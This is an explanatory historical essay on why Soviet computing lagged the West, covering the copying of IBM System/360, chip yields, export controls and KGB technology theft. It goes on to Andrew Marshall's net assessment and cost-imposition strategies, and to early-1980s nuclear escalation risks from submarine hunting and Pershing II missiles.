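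The Soviet Union had more trouble manufacturing computers than designing them. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that the country made about 800 computers in 1970, against about 16,000 in the United States, and that its current models used obsolescent transistors. Little of the best equipment reached civilians. The magazine *Electronics* (1965) noted that none of the computing hardware behind the Soviet space programme seemed to have reached civilian industry. It also noted that the Russians claimed superiority in computers but openly wanted to buy Western ones.

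### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another. The BESM-6 handled data in groups of six bits and the Minsk-32 in groups of seven, while System/360 used eight. In 1966 the Soviet economic plan called for a family of compatible computers, named Ryad ("row") and later the Unified System, or ES.

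In January 1967, a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union's new computers reproduce the structure of IBM's System/360 exactly so that they could run IBM's software. V. K. Levin, who took charge of the preliminary project the next month, explains in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that nobody in the country was making a serious attempt to write the operating systems and other basic software that ordinary users would need. He adds that Lebedev's institute was sceptical of System/360 but did little to offer an alternative.

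Officials also considered buying licences from ICL in Britain or Siemens in Germany, but the foreign currency didn't arrive in time. Translated IBM manuals were already on sale in Soviet bookshops. At the end of 1969 the government chose to copy IBM's System/360, and five East European countries joined the project.

Historians still argue about this decision. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) use declassified archives to show that by 1967 Soviet leaders knew their earlier efforts had failed and the gap was growing. They blame ministries for putting their own interests first and the authorities for ignoring other proposals from leading scientists. Levin thinks the quarrels over which foreign computer to copy mattered little, because the candidates were so similar. He was defending his own project, but he has a point about software, which the critics' preferred designs would still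 have lacked.

Copying was meant to save time and money, but the RYAD project was soon at least three years behind schedule, according to *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a declassified American intelligence paper.

### How many years behind?

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret study finished that March, compared the dates when each country first delivered similar civilian products.

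| Technology | Estimated American lead in early 1985 |
| --- | --- |
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (the ES series) | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance disk drives | about 10 years |

Comparing dates of first delivery understates the Soviet lag, because a factory that makes a few samples counts the same as one that makes millions. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and price would add about four years to the mainframe lag. Other estimates were broadly similar. A 1983 estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put technology for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's, but some important areas of computing as much as 15 years behind. Looking back in 1994, Gorbachev's former science adviser Roald Sagdeev also put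 the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

The first and second generations of ES computers each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM models they copied. A decade of copying kept the Soviet Union from falling further behind in mainframes but did not help it catch up.

### What a copied chip leaves out

A chip's design shows what to make but not how to make it. Manufacturers build up a chip on a slice of silicon in many steps, and a speck of dust or an impurity can ruin it. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random, averaging D per square centimetre, the yield for a chip of area A is

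Y = e^(−AD).

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 0.2 cm² chip | Yield of a 0.8 cm² chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% |
| 5 | 37% | 2% |

A clean factory can make either large or small chips. At five defects per square centimetre, a factory would use about 44 square centimetres of silicon for each working large chip. Four small chips that together did the same job would take only about 2, but they would need more wiring and assembly, and would usually be slower and less reliable.

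Soviet engineers built many of their processors from several small "bit-slice" chips, even in a type of circuit for which Western companies thought the method inefficient. The CIA took this as a sign of poor manufacturing, since the engineers had access to American single-chip processors and had copied some of them.

Low output made the problem worse. American manufacturers improved their yields largely by making huge numbers of chips, which let them quickly find the steps that were causing rejects. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a thousandth and a hundredth of that, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

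Even buying a whole factory might not be enough. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. The cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese machines. The company stopped making plated-wire memory itself in the same year. (The purchase wasn't necessarily foolish, because plated wire resists radiation and American missiles had used it too.)

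Chips also kept improving while Soviet engineers copied them. The CIA thought a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how a captured microprocessor was built. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) found that imported technology in general took two to seven years to go from first interest to operation in a factory. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a copy that appears eight years late has a sixteenth as many components as the newest original (2⁴ = 16). Shortening the delay to four years would raise that to a quarter, but a country that only copies can't take the lead.

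Software was easier to copy than hardware. Once a program reached Moscow, a novice could duplicate it in minutes, and by 1985 the Soviet bloc seemed to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

### The embargo

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, an informal committee that kept lists of goods its members would not sell to communist countries. A 1973 review of the rules for computers, led by Weiss, concluded that the Soviet Union had little money for imports and would spend it on the most powerful machines, which were also the most useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. In March 1974 President Nixon allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers than before, but prohibited the largest and tightened controls on the technology for making them.

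The controls also covered much of the equipment for making chips. Smuggling could get round them, but a Soviet factory that obtained a machine illegally could not call the manufacturer for spare parts, training or repairs. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology* reports a 1985 American indictment alleging that managers at a Spanish company had arranged to sell the Soviet Union two American systems for making integrated circuits. When American officials visited to check that the equipment was still in Spain, their hosts showed them dummies, which experts later identified from photographs.

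In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping propellers in the early 1980s, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the controllers. After the sale became public in 1987, American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to hear, and Congress restricted trade with both companies. The machines probably helped, but some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the Soviet Union, had also revealed how easily the Americans could track its submarines.

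### Line X

In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, set up Directorate T to collect foreign science and technology. Its officers abroad, called Line X, joined many of the delegations that visited American companies as relations improved in the 1970s. Weiss recalls that one visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

Western governments had little proof of the scale of this effort until Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected, began passing documents to French intelligence. The French called him Farewell, and President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. Vetrov's roughly 4,000 documents named more than 200 Line X officers and provided over 100 leads on their sources. Allied governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and Weiss says Line X's work in Europe collapsed.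 The Soviet authorities arrested Vetrov for killing a fellow KGB officer, then discovered his spying and executed him.

In September 1985 the Pentagon published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, an account of the whole Soviet programme. The CIA probably wrote it, since Gates (1985), its deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that recipients would find the graphics and style familiar. Each year, designers in 12 Soviet industries listed the Western technology they wanted. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, passed these requests to the KGB, military intelligence and civilian agencies, and set aside about half a billion roubles a year to pay for them. Between 1976 and 1980 these agencies fully satisfied over 3,500 requests and brought back more than 30,000 pieces of equipment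 and 400,000 documents.

Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years and 35 million roubles. A separate programme bought or smuggled production equipment, including more than 2,500 major pieces for making chips. Soviet factories openly copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and put most of its part number on their own version.

The report credited this equipment with cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. That sounds more alarming than the CIA's secret study six months earlier, which expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind. The two may agree on the facts, since both put the lead in the newest chips at about four to six years, but the public report was meant to persuade companies and allied governments to tighten their controls. The ministries that supplied its savings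 figures also had reason to please the agencies that stole for them, though the report called those figures conservative. It acknowledged that copying would soon become much harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each chip and master more complicated manufacturing methods.

### Did the CIA blow up a pipeline?

Vetrov's documents included lists of what Line X still wanted. Weiss says that in January 1982 he suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply some of these products, altered to fail later. By his account, faulty chips entered Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline.

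He doesn't mention an explosion in that account. The story of one became widely known in 2004, when the columnist William Safire wrote that CIA computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia (reprinted in Taipei Times, 2004). Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, also wrote in a memoir that year that doctored control software had raised the pressure in a pipeline until it burst in the summer of 1982.

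The sabotage programme probably existed, since Reed and Weiss had both worked in Reagan's White House and Weiss's article appeared in the CIA's own journal, but the explosion probably didn't happen as Reed described it. A former KGB officer from the region said in 2004 that the only such accident there in 1982 had been a small one caused by bad construction. Nobody has produced a satellite image or a Soviet record of the larger explosion, though secrecy might explain the lack of documents. The CIA would also have had only about half a year after Weiss's proposal to prepare the software, get the Soviets to steal it and wait for them to install it. Weiss makes at least one other doubtful claim, that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, although it closely resembled the one NASA flew.

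### What did the spying gain?

Nobody has been able to measure the effect of espionage on the whole Soviet economy, but East Germany left unusually good records. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the archives of the Stasi, the East German security service, to count the reports its informants in the West sent between 1970 and 1989. They matched the reports to industries and checked whether East German productivity moved closer to West Germany's in the industries that received more information. They measured total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

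Spying helped East German productivity move closer to West Germany's. One study estimated that without it, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality reports, and it was larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. ITIF (2020) gives a gain of 41% for electronics in its summary of an earlier version of the study, which had a lower overall estimate of 10.3%.

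Spying brought East Germany a large gain for the money spent, but it closed little of the productivity gap with West Germany. ITIF puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's, so East Germany reached about 28% of the Western level. By the published estimate, it would have reached about 24% without the spies. That estimate depends on a comparison between industries. The Stasi may have sent more spies after technology for industries that the government was already favouring with money and engineers, in which case the estimate could include some of the effect of that support. Stolen designs may also have made managers less willing to pay for research at home. Much of the harm would have appeared only later, and the estimate may miss it because East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

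### Weighing the causes

Copying can't have been the original cause of the lag, because the United States was already making about 20 times as many computers as the Soviet Union in 1970, before the first ES machines were in production. Japanese companies also began by licensing and imitating American chips, but by the mid-1980s they led the world in memory chips. Home-grown Soviet designs had trouble too. The Elbrus-1, a computer from Lebedev's old institute, could in theory use ten processors, but one informant knew of only one machine that had even two. Copying probably did make it harder for the Soviet Union to take the lead, because it used up engineers' time and tied them to decisions IBM had made years before.

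The embargo made everything slower and more expensive, and it may have mattered most for the newest equipment. But the Yerevan plant did badly even with Japanese machines it had obtained legally, so lifting the embargo would not have fixed the industry.

Central planning and the small civilian market explain more of the lag. Soviet managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, so they had little reason to stop a production line to improve quality or to risk a new product. A chip factory depends on very pure metals, chemicals and gases from many suppliers, and those suppliers had quotas too. In the West, banks, offices and households bought enough computers to pay for the factories, and found faults by using them. Loren Graham, an MIT historian quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986), thought the gap really grew when computers spread rapidly through the Western civilian economy.

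Secrecy hurt both production and demand. Institutes duplicated each other's work because they didn't know about it, and officials worried that widespread computers would weaken their control of information. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* notes that even after the government decided to teach computing in schools, it scheduled the main part of the programme for 1991 to 2000.

### How the armed forces managed

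The Soviet military got the good components first, and each missile needed only a few. The military also designed its missiles to work despite the weaknesses of their electronics. American Minuteman missiles carried one computer, while Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three doing the same job. If each computer independently has a 5% chance of failing, and the missile follows any two that agree, the system fails about 0.7% of the time. Individual computers did fail in Soviet test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the three-computer system did. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate with nuclear weapons without catching up to the United States in electronics.

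In 1985 the CIA thought, based on little information, that the lag had rarely delayed a particular weapon. The exceptions were systems that had to process a lot of data quickly, such as missile defences and large command networks. The reconnaissance-strike complexes that the General Staff wanted needed the same kind of computing.

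## How did the Pentagon plan for a long technological rivalry?

The Soviet lag in computing was the kind of lasting weakness that some American planners wanted to exploit. The most influential was Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In April 1972 he wrote *Long Term Competition with the Soviets*, a report that stayed partly secret until 2010. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972) is a German translation of the report's summary.

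Marshall expected the arms competition to continue whatever the SALT talks achieved. He called it "for planning purposes, endless", as quoted in The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*. He therefore thought the United States should work out how to do well in the competition instead of asking how to end it.

### A rival with habits and a budget

Supporters of arms control often assumed that each side's forces were a fairly direct response to the other's, so that American restraint would bring Soviet restraint. Marshall thought this was false or very doubtful. The better secret studies had found that the two sides affected each other slowly and in complicated ways. Each government had a more or less fixed amount to spend over a few years, and many organisations with conflicting aims fought over it. Their bargaining delayed and weakened any response to the other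 side.

Yale political scientist Paul Bracken writes in *Net Assessment* (2006) that the Soviet Union never matched its weapons efficiently to American weaknesses. Design bureaus with powerful friends or famous engineers got more than their share of the money, and analysts who looked for a careful strategy behind every Soviet weapon misread what Moscow was doing.

The Soviet government was hard to influence by setting an example, but its habits made it partly predictable. Its budget was also limited. Marshall thought the United States could push it into spending more in some areas, leaving less for weapons that threatened Americans more. He also thought that, over decades, the United States could move the competition towards fields in which it was ahead.

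He also wanted the United States to be more selective. It had tried to lead in every military technology it considered important, but Soviet research was catching up, and in some fields it might be cheaper to let the Soviets lead and follow them. He worried that American planners were using up their budget on expensive protection against unlikely Soviet moves.

Some of his advice was hard to reconcile with arms-race stability. He wrote that a good competitor would not give up the ability to destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos, in the hope that its opponent would do the same. His list of American goals also included keeping the competition stable and making accidental war less likely, and he accepted that the goals would conflict.

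### How to make a net assessment

In March 1973 President Nixon started a programme of national net assessments through the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973). That September *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first assessment, a comparison of what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate similar forces. Marshall headed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from that October until 2015.

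Net assessment is the comparative study of two rivals' long-term strengths, weaknesses and habits. Bracken compares the "net" to net profit, which a company can calculate only by combining its income and costs. Intelligence agencies studied Soviet forces and military planners studied American ones, but often nobody combined the two. Bracken recounts that in the 1950s the engines of Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. The few intelligence officials who knew this could not tell RAND's analysts, who went on overestimating the Soviet threat.

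An analyst begins by choosing a region, such as central Europe, or a type of warfare, such as war at sea. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, describes the four parts of the work that follows. For the armies in Europe, they might have looked like this:

| Part | What the analyst would ask about NATO and the Warsaw Pact |
| --- | --- |
| Trends | How many tanks and guided weapons has each side bought over the past 10 or 20 years? |
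| Doctrine | How does each side plan to fight, for example by attacking in waves? |
| Asymmetries | Where is each side better, for example in numbers or in electronics? |
| Scenarios | How might a war go in 20 years if these trends continue, or if one of them breaks? |

Analysts often explored the scenarios in war games, with a Blue team playing the United States, a Red team playing the opponent and a third team refereeing. Trying to think like the opponent made them less likely to assume that Soviet officers would act as Americans would. The result was a diagnosis, and Marshall's office usually left the defence secretary to decide what to do about it.

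### Weinberger's initiative

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, tried to get the whole Pentagon to plan this way. On 5 February 1986 he told Congress that competitive strategies, plans that set one's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses, would be a major theme for the rest of the administration. He acted largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had worked with Marshall at RAND.

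*New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990), a review that the Pentagon paid for, describes how planners chose an American move, predicted the Soviet response and prepared a counter-response. They started about five years in the future and looked ahead at least 15 to 20 years, while the Pentagon's budget system covered only six. An American move could be a weapon, a new tactic or a change in training. It was meant to get Moscow to shift money to less threatening forces, keep forces that were easy to defeat, replace equipment that had become obsolete, or lose confidence in its plans.

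Weinberger set up a council of the Pentagon's most senior officials and a small office run by a colonel. One task force studied a conventional war centred on Europe, and another studied non-nuclear strategic weapons. Some officials didn't see the need for this. When Weinberger's staff asked for examples of competitive strategies, one service replied that its existing budget plan was a competitive strategy.

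The council met six times between May 1987 and September 1988. By January 1989, when the Reagan administration ended, the initiative had practically stopped. George Bush had supported it in his presidential campaign, but almost two years after he took office the Pentagon still had not decided whether to continue it.

### When does cost imposition pay?

Much of this planning depended on cost imposition, which means making a rival spend more on its answer than one's own move cost. It can be written as a ratio:

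r = rival's cost of response ÷ own cost of action.

If a country spends $10 billion on bombers and its rival spends $25 billion on air defence in response, r is 2.5. But the rival might have bought $15 billion of that air defence anyway. Its response might also force the first country to spend another $5 billion improving the bombers.

| What is counted | Own cost | Rival's cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
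| All of the rival's air defence | $10bn | $25bn | 2.5 |
| Only what the bombers caused | $10bn | $10bn | 1.0 |
| Also the improvements to the bombers | $15bn | $10bn | 0.67 |

A ratio above one can be a bad deal even if it is calculated correctly. If the rival's economy is three times as large as one's own, a ratio of 2 costs the rival a smaller share of its income than it costs one's own country. The CIA thought the Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American one, so on that estimate a ratio of only 0.5 would have burdened the two countries equally. The rival might also pay by cutting consumer goods rather than other weapons.

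The rival may also benefit from its response. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles shot down American aircraft over Vietnam and Israeli aircraft in 1973. These losses were one reason the United States spent money on stealth.

### Bombers and air defence

Weinberger cited American bombers' ability to get through Soviet air defences as a competitive strategy that had already worked. An attacker could choose where to cross, so the Soviet Union had to watch all of its land borders and coasts, which were about 60,000 kilometres long.

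Around 1960, American crews also began training to fly low, which made the defenders' job harder. Because the Earth is curved, a radar 20 metres above flat ground can detect an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, but an aircraft at 100 metres from only about 60 kilometres. A single line of radars along the whole Soviet border would need about 70 radars against high-flying bombers and about 500 against low-flying ones, or more in hilly terrain. Flying low used more fuel and wore out the bombers faster, but it cost the United States much less than the extra radars would have cost the Soviet Union. Cruise missiles and stealth later created new problems for the same defences.

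The Soviet Union even responded to an American bomber that never entered service. In the early 1960s, Soviet engineers designed the MiG-25, a very fast interceptor, partly to counter the planned B-70. The Soviet Union built more than a thousand MiG-25s, although the United States built only two B-70s. The B-70 can't account for all the spending on MiG-25s, because the plane was also meant to intercept fast American spy planes, and many were built for reconnaissance or export.

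The claim about the whole contest is harder to check. According to Breaking Defense, *Strategy in Austerity*, a study by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), said that stealth research so alarmed the Soviets that they spent far more on air defence than the United States spent on the aircraft. The news report gave no figures for either side. The Soviet Union had also been spending heavily on air defence for decades before the US Air Force received its first F-117 stealth aircraft in 1982. Stealth cannot explain that earlier spending, though older bombers could explain some of it.

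Any dollar figure for the Soviet side would also be uncertain. Soviet prices were a poor guide to real costs, so the CIA usually estimated what it would have cost the United States to buy and run the same forces. This method counts a poorly paid Soviet conscript at an American soldier's wage, which matters for air defence because it employed hundreds of thousands of people. According to The National Interest, Marshall often criticised the CIA's work on Soviet spending, but told the agency in 1991 that its estimates had been "the major foundation" for his office's comparisons of military investment.

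The biggest difficulty is estimating how much the Soviet Union would have spent on air defence without the American bombers. According to a study by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had themselves traced the Soviet interest in air defence to Germany's invasion in 1941, which left Soviet leaders determined to protect their territory. They also pointed to the separate air defence service, which had high status and a strong claim on the budget. The Strategic Air Command's bomber force shrank by more than half in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union kept buying interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) warns that models based on American logic could not reliably predict what Moscow would do.

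Supporters of competitive strategies can reply that the strategy worked because of this habit. Andre's guidelines recommend provoking responses that suit the rival's existing preferences, because those are the easiest to predict. That is reasonable, but the more Moscow wanted air defence for its own reasons, the more of it Moscow would have bought even without American bombers. The bombers probably had more effect on which radars and interceptors the Soviet Union bought than on whether it spent heavily on air defence.

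A country can also impose costs on a rival without trying to. In the 1950s the United States built an expensive air-defence network against Soviet bombers, though few of them could have reached the country if Bracken is right about their engines.

### Submarines in home waters

Weinberger's other example was anti-submarine warfare. The United States had listening devices on the sea floor, patrol aircraft, and submarines quiet enough to follow Soviet ones. From the 1970s the Soviet navy kept many of its newer missile submarines in seas close to home, such as the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and used much of its fleet to protect them. Ships and submarines guarding those waters could not attack American convoys in the Atlantic. The United States needed anti-submarine forces to protect the convoys anyway, so the extra pressure on the Soviet navy was fairly cheap.

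The cause is uncertain here too. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarine missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet home waters, so it had less reason to send the submarines into the open ocean, however good American listening devices were. Early comparisons of the two navies did little to settle such questions. In a Department of Defense (1974) memorandum, a reader of one naval net assessment agreed with its message but called its measures "rather crude" and easy to discredit.

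The submarines were also part of the Soviet second-strike capability, so making Moscow afraid of losing them could weaken crisis stability.

### Could anyone check the results?

Marshall admitted that the earlier successes had not come from careful planning. In the cases he knew of, people had done "little detailed analysis" and had thought the benefits "almost self-evident". At most they had roughly estimated what each side would pay. Weinberger's examples were therefore largely after-the-fact interpretations. His initiative was supposed to replace this guesswork with explicit predictions, which would have been easier to test, but it lasted only about three years, and the rival it was designed for soon collapsed.

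Secrecy is a more persistent problem. Skypek notes that many of the original documents on net assessment remain classified and that people mostly learned the method by working with someone who already practised it. The National Interest's critic adds that the office's dealings with its outside contractors were opaque. One of them, CSBA, reportedly got almost $3 million a year, or 40% of its budget, from Marshall's office. CSBA also published the claim about stealth and Soviet air defence, so that claim didn't come from an independent source, though it may still be true.

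The critic also thinks Marshall made an important mistake in consistently believing that the Soviet Union used its military resources more efficiently than the United States. Evidence from Soviet chip factories suggests otherwise. Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who worked with Marshall and wrote his biography, instead credit him with forcing the CIA to reconsider estimates that understated the defence burden on the Soviet economy. The critic doubts those estimates were as bad as they say.

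The method's defenders argue that asking neglected questions is valuable even when the answers are rough. Bracken recalls that the strategist Herman Kahn told Pentagon officials in the 1970s that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn said two junior people had spent a couple of days on the problem, which was more than the Pentagon had done. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that the office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. That is a good result for such a small office if the warnings changed what the Pentagon did. But an office that studies many possible futures will be right about some of them, and because it works in secret, outsiders can't count the ones it got wrong.

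### A frightened rival's cheapest answer

Cost imposition can also push a rival towards a more dangerous posture. If the Soviet Union believed that American missiles could destroy most of its silos, it could build mobile missiles, which are expensive but hard to find. Or it could plan to fire its missiles as soon as its radars indicated an attack, which costs very little but leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm. Cost imposition is meant to leave the rival short of money, which gives it more reason to choose the second option.

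Andre replies that the Pentagon wanted to move the competition into safer areas, partly by getting the Soviets to spend more on defence and less on attack. This is fairly convincing for air defence. An interceptor can't destroy an American city, and ordinary bombers take hours to arrive, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. It is much less convincing for hunting missile submarines or aiming at silos. Marshall had supported counterforce since his early years at RAND and thought that arms controllers worried too much about stability. His critic acknowledges that Marshall does not seem to have wanted a preventive war. He hoped that striking Soviet missiles first would limit the damage if war already looked unavoidable, but Soviet leaders could not be sure that this was the only use Americans intended.

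### The order of March 2025

The office's influence always depended on the defence secretary. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Jim Baker, a retired Air Force colonel, took over from Marshall in 2015.

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment. In his memo, he ordered the civilian staff moved to other jobs, the military staff returned to their services and related contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the same day that the office would be rebuilt to fit the department's priorities. The spokesman didn't explain how its work would change.

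It is unclear whether the office has reopened. An encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Office of Net Assessment*, says the closure was temporary and the office came back with a smaller budget. But the Department of Defense's (2026) June list of senior Pentagon posts puts net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both could be true if a smaller office now works under a different arrangement. The official list is the better source, but it covers posts rather than offices. It is therefore stronger evidence that Marshall's old job is gone than that nobody is doing the work.

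## Did the competition bring nuclear war closer in the early 1980s?

Marshall had accepted that weakening the Soviet Union and keeping the competition stable might conflict. By the early 1980s the United States was hunting Soviet missile submarines near the Soviet coast, developing weapons to strike far behind the front in Europe, and preparing to put fast, accurate nuclear missiles in West Germany. These efforts could have led to nuclear war in two ways. In a conventional war, American forces might have destroyed Soviet nuclear weapons, radars or command posts while attacking other targets, and Soviet leaders might have concluded that a nuclear attack was coming. Or Soviet leaders might have become so afraid of a sudden nuclear strike that they fired first.

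### Submarines in the Barents Sea

Barry Posen, one of the political scientists who thought NATO could hold in Europe, worried about what a long conventional war would do to nuclear forces. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that unless leaders recognised the danger beforehand, the fighting could push them towards decisions they didn't want to make. His book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) argues that this could result naturally from ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air, without an accident or a deliberate choice to use nuclear weapons.

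In a conventional war, NATO aircraft would have attacked air-defence radars and command posts to clear a path to their targets. The Soviet Union might have needed some of these to detect a nuclear attack and respond to it. An officer whose screens had gone blank could not have known whether conventional bombers or nuclear missiles were on the way.

At sea, the danger was greatest off northern Norway. The Soviet Northern Fleet based its missile submarines nearby, along with the attack submarines that threatened NATO's Atlantic convoys. Suppose 20 missile submarines are at sea among many attack submarines, and NATO, unable to reliably tell the two types apart, sinks 5% of the remaining Soviet submarines each day. After two weeks, only about 10 of the 20 are left (20 × 0.95¹⁴). Moscow has lost half of its missile submarines at sea and can estimate when it will lose the rest, even though nobody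 has ordered an attack on Soviet nuclear forces.

Land-based missiles carried most Soviet warheads, so losing submarines would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. But some Soviet specialists doubted that many of those missiles could be fired after an attack. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) reports that Aleksei Kalashnikov, a senior missile specialist, calculated that only 2% could. An institute of the Soviet missile forces put the figure at 10%. The Soviet Union had roughly 1,400 land-based missiles in the early 1980s, so these estimates imply that 28 or 140 could have been fired. Kalashnikov blamed weak communications in particular. Only one military cable, for instance, connected Moscow with the Soviet Far East.

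In its Maritime Strategy, published in 1986 after several years of secret work, the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet submarines, including those carrying nuclear missiles, in their home waters from early in a war. This was a deliberate version of the attacks that Posen feared might happen by accident. The Navy expected the plan to keep Soviet attack submarines at home as guards, and hoped that Moscow would stop fighting as the nuclear balance turned against it. It thought Soviet leaders would not start a nuclear war over their submarines, because American retaliation would do them far more harm than losing the submarines.

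Posen compared this offensive approach with a defensive one, in which NATO would protect its convoys by stopping Soviet attack submarines at a barrier farther south. That would leave the missile submarines alone but would also free the submarines guarding them to attack convoys. The choice depended on how Soviet leaders would react to losing missile submarines in an attack, which had never happened to a nuclear power. A wrong guess by the Navy could have been catastrophic, which favours the defensive plan, though losing too many convoys might have driven NATO to use nuclear weapons itself.

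The problem persisted after the Cold War. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* warns that non-nuclear technologies can make escalation more likely if they threaten an opponent's nuclear forces, or seem to.

### Ten minutes from West Germany

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany and 464 slower cruise missiles in several countries. It did so largely in response to the SS-20, a new mobile Soviet missile that could hit Western Europe. The first Pershing IIs arrived in late November 1983. A Pershing II's flight took about 10 minutes, and a radar in its warhead compared the ground below with a stored image and could steer the warhead to within about 30 metres of its target.

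The 108 missiles carried one warhead each, too few to destroy 1,400 silos but enough to destroy command posts. Soviet officials therefore feared a strike meant to kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. President Carter had added to this fear in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59, a nuclear targeting policy. Hines reports that American officials leaked its main points on purpose. They wanted to strengthen deterrence by showing Soviet leaders that the United States could destroy what they valued most, including their hold on power. But the Soviet officials he interviewed had seen the directive as a plan for a surprise attack on the Soviet leadership.

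Soviet satellites gave at most 25 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States. The General Staff's academy taught that the warning system should alert the high command within three or four minutes. An order to fire took 13 seconds to reach the silos, and the missiles needed about another minute to launch. By a rough estimate, that left 20 minutes to decide whether to fire. For a missile that arrived in 10 minutes, the same steps would leave about 5 minutes, or less if radar detected it late.

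The official American range for the Pershing II was about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its bases, but Soviet officials said the missile could reach the city. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), quotes the commander of the Soviet missile defences, who called the new missiles a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Missiles from American submarines could already reach Moscow within perhaps 15 minutes, but they were much less accurate than the Pershing II.

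### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Much of the evidence about these fears comes from interviews that John Hines, a former Army officer and Pentagon analyst, carried out in Moscow as the Cold War was ending. He did the work for BDM, a defence contractor, and Marshall's office sponsored it. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews with 22 Soviet officials and analysts and seven Americans. The Soviets included Marshal Akhromeyev, missile engineers, Communist Party officials, and General Andrian Danilevich, who reportedly wrote much of what appeared under Ogarkov's name.

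Hines tried to ask all his interviewees the same questions, see them separately, and return to the best informed over several years. Some distrusted him or objected to tape recorders, so parts of the record are notes or summaries written from memory. He could not check their answers against Soviet military archives, because almost all records from after 1963 were closed. Ogarkov agreed to an interview but died before giving one.

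Almost all the Soviet interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. They cited its accurate missiles with multiple warheads, the Pershing II, and NATO's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Many also remembered the German surprise attack of 1941.

A misunderstanding about silos also led the Soviet General Staff to conclude that the Americans intended to fire their silo-based missiles first. Soviet tests in the 1960s had suggested that a nuclear explosion on the ground could disable a silo a kilometre away. Satellite photographs then showed American silos with little overhead protection, close to each other and to their control centres, so the General Staff concluded that the Americans did not expect these missiles to survive an attack. But American planners counted a silo as destroyed only if the damage was permanent and visible from space,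 so their own silos may have looked safer to them.

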